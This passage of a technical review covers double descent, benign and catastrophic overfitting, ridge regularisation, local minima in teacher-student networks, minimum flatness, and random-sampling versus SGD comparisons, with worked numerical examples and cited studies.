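Below the threshold, all excess error is variance. Above it, the r² term is bias. The n examples cover only n of the d directions in which the weights can vary, so the minimum-norm fit misses a share 1 − n/d of the signal. The σ² term is variance, which falls as the fit to the noise is spread over more features. The table uses r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. With these values, always predicting zero gives an excess error of 1.

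| γ | Features for 100 examples | Bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The model with 1,000 features does far better than the one with 110, but only slightly better than always predicting zero. With these values of r² and σ², the best over-parameterised model has twice as many features as examples, but its excess error is still three times that of the model with 50 features. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, every over-parameterised minimum-norm fit does worse than predicting zero.

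In the table, the true function always uses all d features, so the problem changes with d, and the rows do not show the effect of using larger models on one fixed problem. The function depends on 50 features in one row and 200 in another, and 100 examples are too few to learn 200 weights. Adding parameters moves a model past the peak in test error, but does not bring its error below that of a small model that already contains every relevant feature.

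### When the larger model wins

In practice, a small model usually leaves out something relevant. Hastie and colleagues represent this by making the answer depend on many more features than the model contains, so enlarging the model adds relevant features without changing the problem. An omitted feature causes error both because the model cannot use its signal and because that signal acts as extra noise when the model fits the other weights.

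Suppose that the most important features come first, and that the omitted ones account for a share 1/(1 + γ)² of the signal. With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25 as before, the lowest excess error is about 0.93 below the threshold, at γ = 0.2, and 0.84 above it, at γ = 3. The larger model is better, but neither is much better than always predicting zero.

Extra features help more when they overlap. In another of Hastie and colleagues' models, a few hidden quantities determine the answer, and every feature is a noisy measurement of a mixture of them. Each new feature adds information about the same quantities, and the measurement errors average out. In simulations with 20 hidden quantities, excess error fell steadily beyond the threshold and was lowest for the largest models. This happens because the inputs vary most in the directions that matter for the answer. If the true weights are instead spread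 evenly over the high-variance and low-variance directions, the curve has much the same shape as for equal features.

A large model that fits noisy answers exactly also fits the noise. This can be harmless if the model has a great many features with very small variance. Suppose there are 50 examples in which the answer is an ordinary feature x, with variance 1, plus noise of variance 0.25, and we add 10,000 irrelevant random features, each with variance 1/10,000. Each example's added features have a total squared length of about 1 and are nearly perpendicular to those of every other example. The model can therefore use them to fit the noise in that example with little effect on its other predictions.

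The small features add an error of about 50 × 0.25/10,000 = 0.00125 to predictions for new examples. They also reduce the weight on x by about 2 per cent, as a mild ridge penalty would. The model has 10,001 parameters and fits all 50 noisy answers exactly, yet its total excess error is about 0.006, compared with 0.005 for a regression on x alone. This result depends on the number of small features. With only 100, each with a variance of 1/100, the noise would add an error of about 0.25.

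Bartlett and colleagues generalise this result by splitting the minimum-norm fit into a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise. For features without heavy tails, the spiky part is harmless exactly when the data have few high-variance directions and very many low-variance ones that together carry little variance. They call this effect self-induced regularisation, as distinct from implicit regularisation, because it comes from the variances in the data and not from gradient descent. Over-parameterisation alone therefore does not guarantee that fitting the noise is harmless, because a dataset may not have the right variances.

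### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their test error on a fixed task as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. "Overfitting" here has its literal meaning of fitting the noise in the training data.

- **Benign:** the error approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve.
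- **Tempered:** the error settles at a finite level above that minimum. In classification, this level is still better than guessing.
- **Catastrophic:** the error grows without limit in regression, or approaches that of random guessing in classification.

Joining noisy points on a graph with straight lines is tempered overfitting, because the lines fit the noise but never stray far beyond it. Fitting a polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every point is catastrophic overfitting.

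Mallinar and colleagues worked out which kernel methods belong to each category. A kernel represents some patterns strongly and others, usually the more finely detailed ones, weakly. If the strength of the i-th pattern falls like i⁻ᵃ, with a > 1, an exact fit to noisy data has an excess error of (a − 1)σ². The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network has a = (k + 1)/k for k-dimensional inputs, so its excess error is roughly σ²/k. With σ² = 0.25, that is 0.25 for one input dimension, 0.025 for ten and 0.0025 for a hundred. The strengths fall much faster in the widely used Gaussian kernel, and its exact fits are catastrophic. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but the researchers' simulations agreed with it.

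At low input dimension, fitting noisy data exactly leads to tempered overfitting with a ReLU kernel and catastrophic overfitting with a Gaussian one. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes the overfitting benign with either kernel. Bartlett and colleagues also review a kernel with fixed input dimension that cannot produce benign overfitting. Most proofs of benign overfitting assume that the number of input dimensions exceeds the number of examples or grows with it.

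This distinction applies to small datasets too. With 50 patients and 10 measurements each, fitting the noise will probably do some lasting harm. With 20,000 gene readings each, fitting the noise can be harmless, but the bias may be large because 50 examples cover so few directions. The categories describe what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, so they do not give the error at 50 examples. In Mallinar and colleagues' simulations, the Gaussian kernel's error began to diverge only beyond a certain number of examples, which rose with the input dimension. A method that is catastrophic in the limit may therefore look acceptable on a small dataset.

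Neural networks behaved like the ReLU kernel. Mallinar and colleagues trained image classifiers to fit labels that included deliberate errors. Test error rose with the share of wrong labels, and more data did not remove the effect. Early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the noise, brought the error close to zero on one task, telling the digits 0 and 1 apart. In another experiment, a network had to learn a constant from noisy labels. Its test error was close to the best possible early in training, then rose as the network fitted the noise.

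### Ridge penalties and the effect of more data

Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the example with one feature of value 0.1 and an answer of 0.6, the fitted weight is 0.1 × 0.6/(0.1² + λ). This is 6 without a penalty and 0.23 with λ = 0.25. The penalty has the most effect in directions the data barely cover, where noise does the most damage, so it removes the peak in test error.

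Hastie and colleagues proved that the best penalty is λ = σ²γ/r² when all features are equally important. Their formula gives the following results for r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| γ | Excess error, minimum-norm fit | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

At γ = 10 the penalty hardly helps, because most of the error comes from directions the examples do not cover. In the problem with omitted features, the best ridge penalty lowers the excess error to about 0.66 near γ = 1, compared with 0.84 for the best minimum-norm fit at γ = 3. The best size for a tuned model is therefore close to the size at which the untuned model does worst, so some of the advantage of very large models comes from comparing them with small models that have no penalty. In the model with hidden quantities, by contrast, the best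 penalty approaches zero when there are many more features than examples, because the noise in the features already acts as a penalty.

Choosing λ requires an estimate of test error. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates it by fitting the model n times, each time leaving out one example and predicting it. Hastie and colleagues proved that, for equally important features, the λ chosen this way does as well as the best one when n and d are large. With 20 examples, the estimate is much rougher because it averages only 20 squared errors.

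Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, tested penalties in random-feature models using 3,000 digit images. As they raised the penalty, training error increased, test error fell and its peak disappeared. They also used a tiny penalty, λ = 10⁻⁸, to pull the weights towards a random point at a distance R from zero. With R = 0 they saw double descent. As R grew, test error beyond the threshold rose, although the solutions fitted the training data equally well. In these models, extra parameters help only if something also steers training towards small weights.

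Without a penalty, more data can increase test error. With 100 features, a fixed true function, and r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25 again, the formula for the minimum-norm fit gives an excess error of 0.75 with 50 examples, 2.35 with 90 and 0.25 with 200. The model with 90 examples does worse because it is close to the threshold, where the data determine almost all the weights but determine some of them badly. With the best ridge penalty, the error falls steadily from 0.64 to 0.43 to 0.18. *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) reports that experiments at OpenAI on deep networks also found that test error does not always fall as the training set grows, and that they found double descent in large models trained on small datasets with noisy labels.

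### Double descent in neural networks, and its critics

When a network has to match numerical targets exactly, the threshold number of parameters is roughly the number of examples times the number of outputs. Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digit images with ten outputs, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. By this rule, a dataset with 50 examples, ten features and one output has its threshold at about 50 parameters, or four hidden units, so networks in ordinary use are far beyond the peak.

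Belkin and colleagues point out that local optima can hide the double descent curve. When a network has too few parameters to fit the data, SGD may stop at quite different solutions depending on the initial weights. Adding units may then fail to lower the training error, and both training and test error can vary so much that the peak is invisible. To reduce this variation, they trained the networks too small to fit the data in order of increasing size, starting each from the weights of the previous one and giving the added units random weights. Larger networks had little difficulty fitting the data, so these started from fresh random weights.

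Sa-Couto and colleagues argue that this procedure created the second descent. They repeated the experiment on 4,200 digit images and varied the size at which they stopped reusing weights. Test error began its second descent at that size, not at the threshold. When they never stopped reusing weights, the second descent disappeared and test error got even worse. They attribute this to the length of training. A network with reused weights has in effect trained through every smaller size, which lets its weights grow large, while a network with fresh weights stays closer to its small starting values.

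Belkin and colleagues had also run the experiment without reusing weights. The results varied more and training loss no longer fell steadily with size, but they report that double descent was "still clearly discernible". This run is better evidence than the main one because every network size was trained the same way, although it used only the digit images. Sa-Couto and colleagues' results still show that the position of the second descent can be an artefact of the procedure. When they used small random weights and early stopping at every size, test error tended to fall as the networks grew. The dispute is therefore more about the peak in test error than about whether large networks do well on digits.

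*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions how much the peak matters in practice. It argues that double descent should not be expected with early stopping and SGD, which may be why it is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. It also warns that parameter count may be a poor measure of a non-linear model's complexity.

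*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses effective dimensionality instead of the parameter count. Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. In both a linear model and ResNet-18, an image classifier, it rose up to the threshold and then fell, so beyond the peak a model with more parameters can be simpler in this sense. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the same subject in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step.

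### Extra width when training does not interpolate

All the benefits of size described so far depend on which solution training reaches. In *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) studied a case where SGD does not favour a good one. They generated data with a two-layer "teacher" network of M hidden units and added noise of variance σ² to its outputs. They trained a "student" network with K ≥ M hidden units, which gave it L = K − M more units than the task required. Training was one-pass, with SGD using each example only once, so the student did not interpolate and the minimum-norm argument does not apply.

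When the researchers trained only the first layer, test error increased with every extra unit. For units with an S-shaped activation function, a small learning rate η and little noise, the final error is about

(ησ²/2π)(L + M/√3).

With a teacher of 4 units, a student with 14 units has 5.3 times the error of a student with 4. The 10 extra units aren't needed to match the teacher, but the noise in each example still changes their weights. The error also grew in proportion to L in simulations with ReLU units. The pattern held with mini-batches and with real digit images as inputs, and weight decay did not help. Lowering the learning rate reduces the error, but training then takes longer and so needs more examples.

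In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, the later version of the work, Goldt, Advani and colleagues trained both layers and got a different result. With S-shaped units, test error fell as the student got wider. Several student units learned the same teacher unit, and the second layer averaged their outputs, which cancelled some of the noise. With ReLU or linear units, the error stayed about the same at every width. The data and the algorithm were the same in each case, so the effect of width depended on the activation function and on which layers were trained.

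Goldt and colleagues also simulated training only the first layer, with SGD passing repeatedly through a training set of fixed size. With 39,200 examples of 784 inputs each, the best non-linear student had as many units as its teacher. With 3,136 examples, the best non-linear student was wider than its teacher, while linear students still did worse with every added unit. However, even the smaller set had four examples per input, and the noise was slight, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

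## Local minima: failing to fit, and fitting badly

Goldt and colleagues used teacher and student networks to measure test error, but the same set-up can also isolate training error. If the teacher's outputs contain no noise, a student with as many hidden units as the teacher can fit every example exactly, because the teacher's own weights would do so. If the student's training loss still ends above zero, the search has failed to find an exact fit that exists. Any student with more hidden units than the teacher is over-parameterised, however many examples there are.

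### How a narrow network gets stuck

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained student networks on a teacher network with four hidden units, using 50 random starts for each student width. Students with five hidden units often failed to reach a global minimum, while those with 45 reached one from every start.

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, studied students with as many units as their teachers. They trained 50 students on each teacher, using 10,000 random inputs, and counted a run as a success only if the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. Four-unit students often got stuck. They did best when the teacher's units pointed in very different directions and had output weights of both signs, and worst when the units pointed in similar directions and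 their output weights all had the same sign. Success became rarer as teachers and students grew together, and more common as the number of input features rose. A four-unit student with two input features has only 17 parameters, far fewer than the 10,000 inputs, so a shortage of data did not cause these failures.

Some students fail because a unit stops responding to the data. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, wx + b), so it is active on one side of a boundary and outputs zero on the other. Suppose the training inputs all lie between −2 and 2, and a unit has w = 1 and b = −1, so its boundary is at 1. If training lowers b to −3, the boundary moves to 3 and the unit outputs zero for every example. Its gradient is then also zero, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it. If training instead raises b to 3, the unit is active for every example and contributes only a straight line. It can remain in that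 state if its output weight has the wrong sign.

Other students fail even though all their boundaries are still inside the data. When a teacher has two units with output weights of opposite sign, both student units can converge to the same teacher unit, leaving the other teacher unit unmatched.

Whether a student matches its teacher depends heavily on its starting weights. In experiments with a single unit, no student whose output weight began with the wrong sign ever matched its teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues reasoned that the boundary leaves the data before the sign can change, so they made the output weights learn faster and the biases (the b terms) more slowly. This raised the success rate substantially, whereas switching to Adam did not. Better training settings can therefore avoid some bad minima. The researchers also mention earlier work in which even students twice as wide as their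 teachers rarely matched the hardest teachers, so width alone is not always enough.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that training problems with 6 to 20 units can have local minima that are not global, even in a simple setting where the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the target is a sum of ReLU units with orthogonal weight vectors. In their experiments, the chance of ending in one of these minima was quite high and rose with the size of the network, but adding a few more units than the target needed reduced it drastically.

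### Why extra width helps

When a network is stuck at a local minimum, adding a unit can let the loss fall further. Suppose the network's errors on three examples, measured as the answer minus the prediction, are 2, −1 and 0. We add a unit that outputs 1 for the first example and 0 for the other two, with an output weight of zero so that the predictions do not change at first. Raising this weight from 0 to 2 steadily lowers the sum of squared errors from 5 to 1.

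The same reasoning shows when no bad minimum can remain. Let rᵢ be the error on example i and hⱼ(xᵢ) the output of hidden unit j on that example. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to unit j's output weight is

−(2/n) Σᵢ rᵢ hⱼ(xᵢ).

At a local minimum, for every hidden unit, the sum over examples of the unit's output times the network's error is zero. The list of errors is therefore perpendicular to each unit's list of outputs. If there are n examples and n of these output lists are linearly independent, the errors must all be zero, so the network fits every example. With 50 examples, this condition requires at least 50 hidden units.

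However, training also changes the hidden units, and it could end at a point where their outputs are no longer independent, for example because some units have died. Theorems on global convergence need assumptions that prevent this. According to Fang, Dong and Zhang's (2020) review, *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, the neural tangent kernel results rely on lazy training, which requires extreme width, random starting weights and a suitable scaling of the output. They also require the loss to be a convex function of the network's output. These conditions make training a convex problem, but the hidden units learn almost nothing. Fang and colleagues also describe mean-field theory, which treats an infinitely wide network as a distribution of units, and consider it a more realistic model of practical networks.

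Şimşek and colleagues explain the effect of width through symmetry. A four-unit student that copies a four-unit teacher can arrange its units in 24 orders, which gives 24 separate global minima. They proved that adding a fifth unit connects all of them. If the spare unit has an output weight of zero, its incoming weights can change until it duplicates another unit. The output weight can then shift gradually from the original to the duplicate, which makes the original the spare. The network computes the same function throughout, and repeating these steps can produce any order.

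They also counted the flat pieces that make up this connected set and compared the total with the number of pieces made up of stationary points, many of them saddle points, that a wide network inherits from narrower ones by duplicating units. By their formulas, a five-unit student has 360 pieces of global minima and 181 inherited pieces, if each narrower network has only one stationary point apart from reorderings of its units. At 45 units, there are fewer than three inherited pieces for every million pieces of global minima. The count is consistent with the effect of width but does not predict success rates, since five-unit students often failed even though their global minima outnumbered the inherited pieces. It also leaves out stationary points that arise in other ways, such as from dead units.

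Width can also make training faster. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, so it moves slowly along directions where the loss is nearly flat. The ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero curvature is the condition number. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar et al., 2026) shows how splitting a unit can reduce it. Suppose the curvature at a minimum is 1 along a ReLU unit's incoming weight and 4 along its output weight, and the two weights do not interact. Replacing the unit with two units, each with half the incoming weight and the same output weight, leaves the network's function unchanged but doubles the curvature along the incoming weights and halves it along the output weights. Both are now 2, so the condition number falls from 4 to 1.

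Splitting a unit does not always help, and training may not find the better-shaped minimum. However, Sareen and colleagues also proved that, once a network is wide enough, widening it further makes training more likely to start near a global minimum. In their experiments, wider networks had smaller condition numbers and converged faster.

Choromanska and colleagues argued from an experiment and a spin-glass model that poor local minima become rarer as networks grow. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on digit images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. After they rescaled the losses to make the widths comparable, test loss varied much less among the wide networks than among the narrow ones. In the model, local minima lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number outside the band shrinks exponentially with network size.

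Over-parameterisation therefore helps optimisation, which explains why a wide network reaches a low training loss but not why it predicts well on new data. Failure to fit is also an unlikely cause of overfitting on small datasets, because networks of ordinary width can easily fit them. It is a more serious problem for anyone who shrinks a network to avoid overfitting. A network with four units has less capacity to memorise noise, but gradient descent is more likely to miss its best fit.

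### Minima that more data would remove

Local minima can also matter when a network fits all its training examples. A small training set can produce minima in the training loss that would not exist with more data. Suppose the true function is sin(x) and the model is sin(wx), so the correct w is 1. With one training example, at x = 1, the squared loss is zero at w = 1 but also at w ≈ 2.14, because sin(2.14) ≈ sin(1). Gradient descent from w = 2 with small steps converges to 2.14. If we add a second example at x = 1.5, the model with w = 2.14 predicts −0.07 where the true value is 1.00. The minimum at 2.14 disappears, and gradient descent from w = 2 converges to w = 1.

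With one example, w = 2.14 is also a global minimum, so even a solver that guarantees one could return it.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared minima of this kind in real networks. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on subsets as small as 60 images, then evaluated all of them on the same 60 images. To estimate the volume of the basin around each minimum in parameter space, they moved from the trained weights in 500 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss on those 60 images rose above 0.1. For a network with N parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ, so even with only 1,000 parameters, a basin that is 10 per cent wider in every direction has more than 10⁴¹ times the volume.

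The networks trained on 60 images had much larger basins than those trained on all 60,000, and by most measures they could also move further in random directions before the loss rose. Their minima were flatter, yet they generalised far worse. Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR10 when they kept only 50 images, or 0.1 per cent of the data.

| Data, network and training method | Test accuracy, all training images | Test accuracy, 0.1% of them |
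|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, AdamW | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 97.9% | 68.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected, SAM | 97.8% | 67.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional, AdamW | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected, AdamW | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, AdamW | 75.5% | 23.0% |

AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) searches for flat minima by reducing the highest loss near the current weights. With 60 images, switching the training method changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, while training on the full set raised it by about 30.

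A minimum that generalises well therefore exists in the loss landscape of the 60 images, but gradient descent does not reach it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the minimum's tiny volume. Its existence does not show that a better optimiser could have found it from the 60 images alone, because the network that reached it had also learned from 59,940 others. The training loss on the 60 images does not distinguish this network from the many others that fit them.

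### Flat and sharp minima

Looking for sharp minima instead would not help, because most of them generalise badly. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on 6,000 correctly labelled digits plus extra digits with wrong labels. These networks still fitted the 6,000 correct examples but generalised worse and had much smaller basins than networks trained on the correct examples alone. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3 per cent of the original set was enough to shrink the basins noticeably.

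Within a single dataset, flatter minima tended to generalise better. SAM and small mini-batches both led to larger basins and somewhat higher accuracy. This pattern failed when Fan and colleagues compared minima from datasets of different sizes. It also failed once on a fixed dataset, when they trained a network on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96, using about a third of the possible examples. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) barely changed the training loss, but the basin shrank considerably and test accuracy rose sharply.

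The volume estimates are rough because they include only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach, and a single unusually flat direction can dominate the average. In image classification, the differences between minima were far larger than this uncertainty. In modular arithmetic and a task of separating points on a spiral, the differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds, and training did not always find the largest minimum.

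Researchers have also found that low-loss paths often connect the minima reached by separate training runs. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) suggest why training does not drift along such a path towards a better solution. They found that curvature rises along these paths away from the minima, so the noise in training pushes the weights back towards one end, even where the loss is almost level. Training may therefore fail to reach a better solution even when a low-loss path leads to it.

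### Deeper minima that generalise worse

In the examples so far, the good and bad solutions fit the training data about equally well, but in the two-variable problem of Lan and colleagues, a bad solution can fit better than a good one. Each of their 30 candidate functions has a minimum at (7, 7) and one other critical point, placed at random at one of eight locations. This second point is a minimum 65 per cent of the time and a maximum otherwise.

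In the training set Lan and colleagues illustrate, the random draw put the deeper, spurious minimum at (7, 1), but SGD still converged to (7, 7). Every function has a minimum at (7, 7), so the gradient there is small whichever functions a mini-batch contains. At (7, 1) the functions' gradients differ, so the mini-batch gradient varies from step to step and keeps moving the weights. SGD does not always escape such a minimum, and they also show a starting point from which it generalised poorly. A solver that found the global minimum of this training loss would have returned (7, 1), the worse solution.

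Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, found a similar effect in trained networks. They compared SGD, using mini-batches of 64 images, with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. At each step, L-BFGS uses all the training data, estimates the curvature of the loss to choose a direction, and then searches along it for the best step size. They trained four types of network on 50,000 MNIST images, from 75 random starts with each method, and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

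L-BFGS reached a considerably lower training loss than SGD in all four networks. But in all except an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, L-BFGS's test loss rose sharply as training continued, and SGD's solutions generalised better. In those three networks, the L-BFGS solutions were also more isolated. When Yu and Morozov searched for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs of solutions, the highest loss along the path was usually greater for L-BFGS than for SGD.

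This experiment does not isolate the effect of reaching a deeper minimum, because SGD and L-BFGS differ in mini-batch noise as well as in their use of curvature. It also did not use a small dataset. Its most useful result is that the two methods had similar test losses when the researchers stopped each run at its lowest test loss. L-BFGS had passed through solutions about as good as SGD's and then continued to worse ones. Because the researchers used the test set to choose when to stop, the stopped runs of both methods look somewhat better than they would on fresh data.

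### Which objective to minimise

These results support a serious objection to the local-optima account. If training loss is a poor guide to test loss, a better optimiser can make overfitting worse. Choromanska and colleagues made this argument in 2014, partly because the correlation between training and test loss across their networks fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500.

Their evidence was indirect. The correlation was still positive at 500 units, so networks with a lower training loss tended to have a lower test loss. Wide networks also reach similar training losses, and a narrower range can weaken a correlation by itself. The researchers predicted that a global minimum would often overfit, but they did not find one and test it, since their theory implies that reaching one takes an exponentially long time.

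Linear regression gives clearer evidence because its training problem is convex. In the formulas of Hastie and colleagues, the minimum-norm fit is a global minimum of the training loss, yet it can do worse on new data than always predicting zero when there are about as many features as examples. Severe overfitting therefore does not require poor local minima.

In the same example, the best ridge penalty removes most of that error, and the penalised solution is also a global minimum, but of the training loss plus the penalty. Those who favour global optimisation can therefore reply that the objective being minimised should be well regularised, and that a local minimum of that objective is a real defect. Ergen and Pilanci's convex reformulation, for instance, includes weight decay. Yu and Morozov's results are also consistent with this reply. The L-BFGS weights were more spread out and tended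 to be larger than SGD's, which a penalty on squared weights would discourage, and early stopping removed most of the difference in test loss.

Another experiment by Lan and colleagues supports adding a penalty when data are scarce. They used 40 noisy examples with 100 features, only five of which affected the answer, and a model in which each weight is a product of two parameters. They added two penalties to SGD that use the variation in gradients between examples to estimate how far the solution would change if one training example were replaced. In most settings, the penalties gave a lower test loss than plain SGD, so mini-batch noise did not provide all the regularisation that this small dataset needed. With a suitable balance of the two penalties, the best test loss was 14 per cent lower than with only one.

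The reply depends on choosing a good penalty, as Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, show. They studied two-layer ReLU networks whose output is multiplied by 1/α, with a penalty of strength β on squared weights. For one example with x = 1 and y = 5, their objective reduces to finding the slope s that minimises

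½(s − 5)² + αβ|s|.

The solution is s = 5 − αβ, or zero if αβ is 5 or more. With α = 1,024, a penalty of β = 0.001 gives a slope of 3.98, but β = 0.01 gives zero. More generally, Eshima and Yamada proved that if β shrinks more slowly than 1/α as the network widens, the only global minimum in a wide enough network has every weight equal to zero, so the network predicts zero for every input.

They tested this on Yacht Hydrodynamics, a small public dataset. When β was larger than 1/α, SGD converged to zero weights, as the theorem predicts, but Adam did not. Adam avoided this useless model by missing the global minimum. A proof of global optimality is therefore only as useful as the objective, and a small dataset gives researchers few examples for choosing β.

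An experiment could decide between the objection and the reply by separating the effect of the objective from the effect of how well it is optimised. Researchers would train the same network on many small datasets, with and without a weight penalty. For each objective, they would run SGD to convergence from many starts and also use a solver that reaches a proven optimum, which is possible for some two-layer networks. They would choose the penalty separately for each method, using examples held out from both training and testing. For every run, they would report the training loss, the penalty, the gap between the objective value and its global minimum, and the test error.

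If local minima cause overfitting, SGD should often stop above the global minimum of the penalised objective, and runs that stop further above it should have higher test error. The globally optimal network should then predict better than a typical SGD run, even with the penalty tuned for each method. If the objection is right, closing the gap to the global minimum should leave test error unchanged or increase it. If SGD reaches the global minimum from nearly every start, local minima cannot explain the overfitting that remains.

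Researchers would need the runs without a penalty to separate the penalty's effect from the solver's. They would also have to repeat the comparison at several training-set sizes and network widths, because narrow and wide networks can have high test errors for different reasons.

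## Replacing gradient descent with random sampling

Yu and Morozov found that SGD and L-BFGS reached different solutions, but this comparison does not show how much either optimiser adds to what the network would do anyway. Measuring that requires a method with no preference among the solutions that fit the training data, and Guess and Check comes close. It draws all of a network's weights at random, repeating this until the network classifies every training example correctly, then returns that network without adjusting it.

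Guess and Check can use the same network and data as gradient descent, and both end with a perfect fit. Any difference in test error must then come from which of the fitting networks each method finds. If Guess and Check reaches as low a test error as gradient descent, the architecture is enough to explain generalisation, because it determines which functions random weights tend to produce. If gradient descent reaches a lower test error, its implicit regularisation also contributes.

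### Sampling among the solutions that fit

Suppose each input is an arrow that can point in any direction, and its correct label is positive if it points within 90 degrees of north. The model is a linear classifier whose two weights also define a direction, and it labels an input positive if the input points within 90 degrees of that direction. A model that points 45 degrees away from north mislabels a quarter of all inputs.

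Suppose the training set contains one positive example, 30 degrees east of north. Half of all directions fit it, from 60 degrees west to 120 degrees east. Guess and Check picks any of these with equal probability, and its average error is 28 per cent. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin direction, which here is the direction of the example, with an error of 17 per cent. If we add a second positive example, 40 degrees west of north, only the directions from 60 degrees west to 50 degrees east still fit. The average error of sampling falls to 15 per cent. Gradient descent now approaches the direction midway between the two examples, 5 degrees west of north, and its error falls to 3 per cent.

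The volume hypothesis is that most of the weight settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, generalise well. In the example with two arrows, only a third of the fitting directions have an error below 10 per cent, so the hypothesis fails by that standard. It becomes true as more training examples rule out the poor directions.

The hypothesis is about the total volume of all good solutions, but Fan and colleagues measured the volumes of single minima on small and large datasets. They note that many small minima can together fill more space than a few large ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also measures the volume around individual networks. It found smaller volumes around networks that generalised badly because of misleading training data, but more research is needed, according to the paper, to confirm a specific version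 of the hypothesis.

Guess and Check is practical only for tiny training sets. A function that labelled two-class images by coin flips would fit n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ. Guess and Check would then need about 65,000 draws on average for 16 examples, 4.3 billion for 32 and 10¹⁵ for 50. At a million draws a second, 50 examples would take about 36 years. With ten classes, 30 examples would need 10³⁰ draws. A random network's chance of fitting differs from that of coin flips, and can be lower with very few examples because many random networks give every image the same label. The number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples, which is why Peleg and Hein used two classes and at most a few dozen images in their main experiments.

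### How starting weights changed the result

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* after comparing Guess and Check with SGD. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10. They sampled each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network was large enough to overfit, since it could classify every training image correctly while getting 10,000 test images wrong. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues report that sampled networks nevertheless performed much like those trained by SGD, and much better than linear models.

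For this comparison, Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks into bins by training loss and compared test accuracy within each bin. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do "much much better" without the binning, because most sampled networks have a higher loss. On larger training sets, they also tested two search methods that need no gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and a random greedy search tries changes near the best weights found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, but neither samples evenly from the networks that fit the training data, and Chiang and colleagues did not count these results as direct support for the volume hypothesis.

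Peleg and Hein traced much of the similarity between SGD and Guess and Check to the starting weights. With each method, they generated 2,000 LeNet models that fit the same 16 images, eight each of the digits 0 and 7, and tested them on 2,008 other images. SGD ran for 60 epochs with batches of two, without weight decay or data augmentation. When both methods drew weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for Guess and Check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's starting weights to its size, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess and Check's accuracy stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change which class the network predicts.

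Large starting weights slow SGD down because they make the network's outputs large. Multiplying the weights in all five layers of LeNet by 5 multiplies the output by 5⁵ = 3,125, if we ignore the bias terms. A correct prediction with a score of 0.01 would then score about 31. As in logistic regression, an example's gradient shrinks as its score grows, and here the factor that scales the gradient falls from about 0.5 to less than a trillionth. SGD therefore almost stops as soon as it classifies every image correctly, while some images are still close to the decision boundary. This lowers test accuracy even though SGD isn't stuck in a local minimum.

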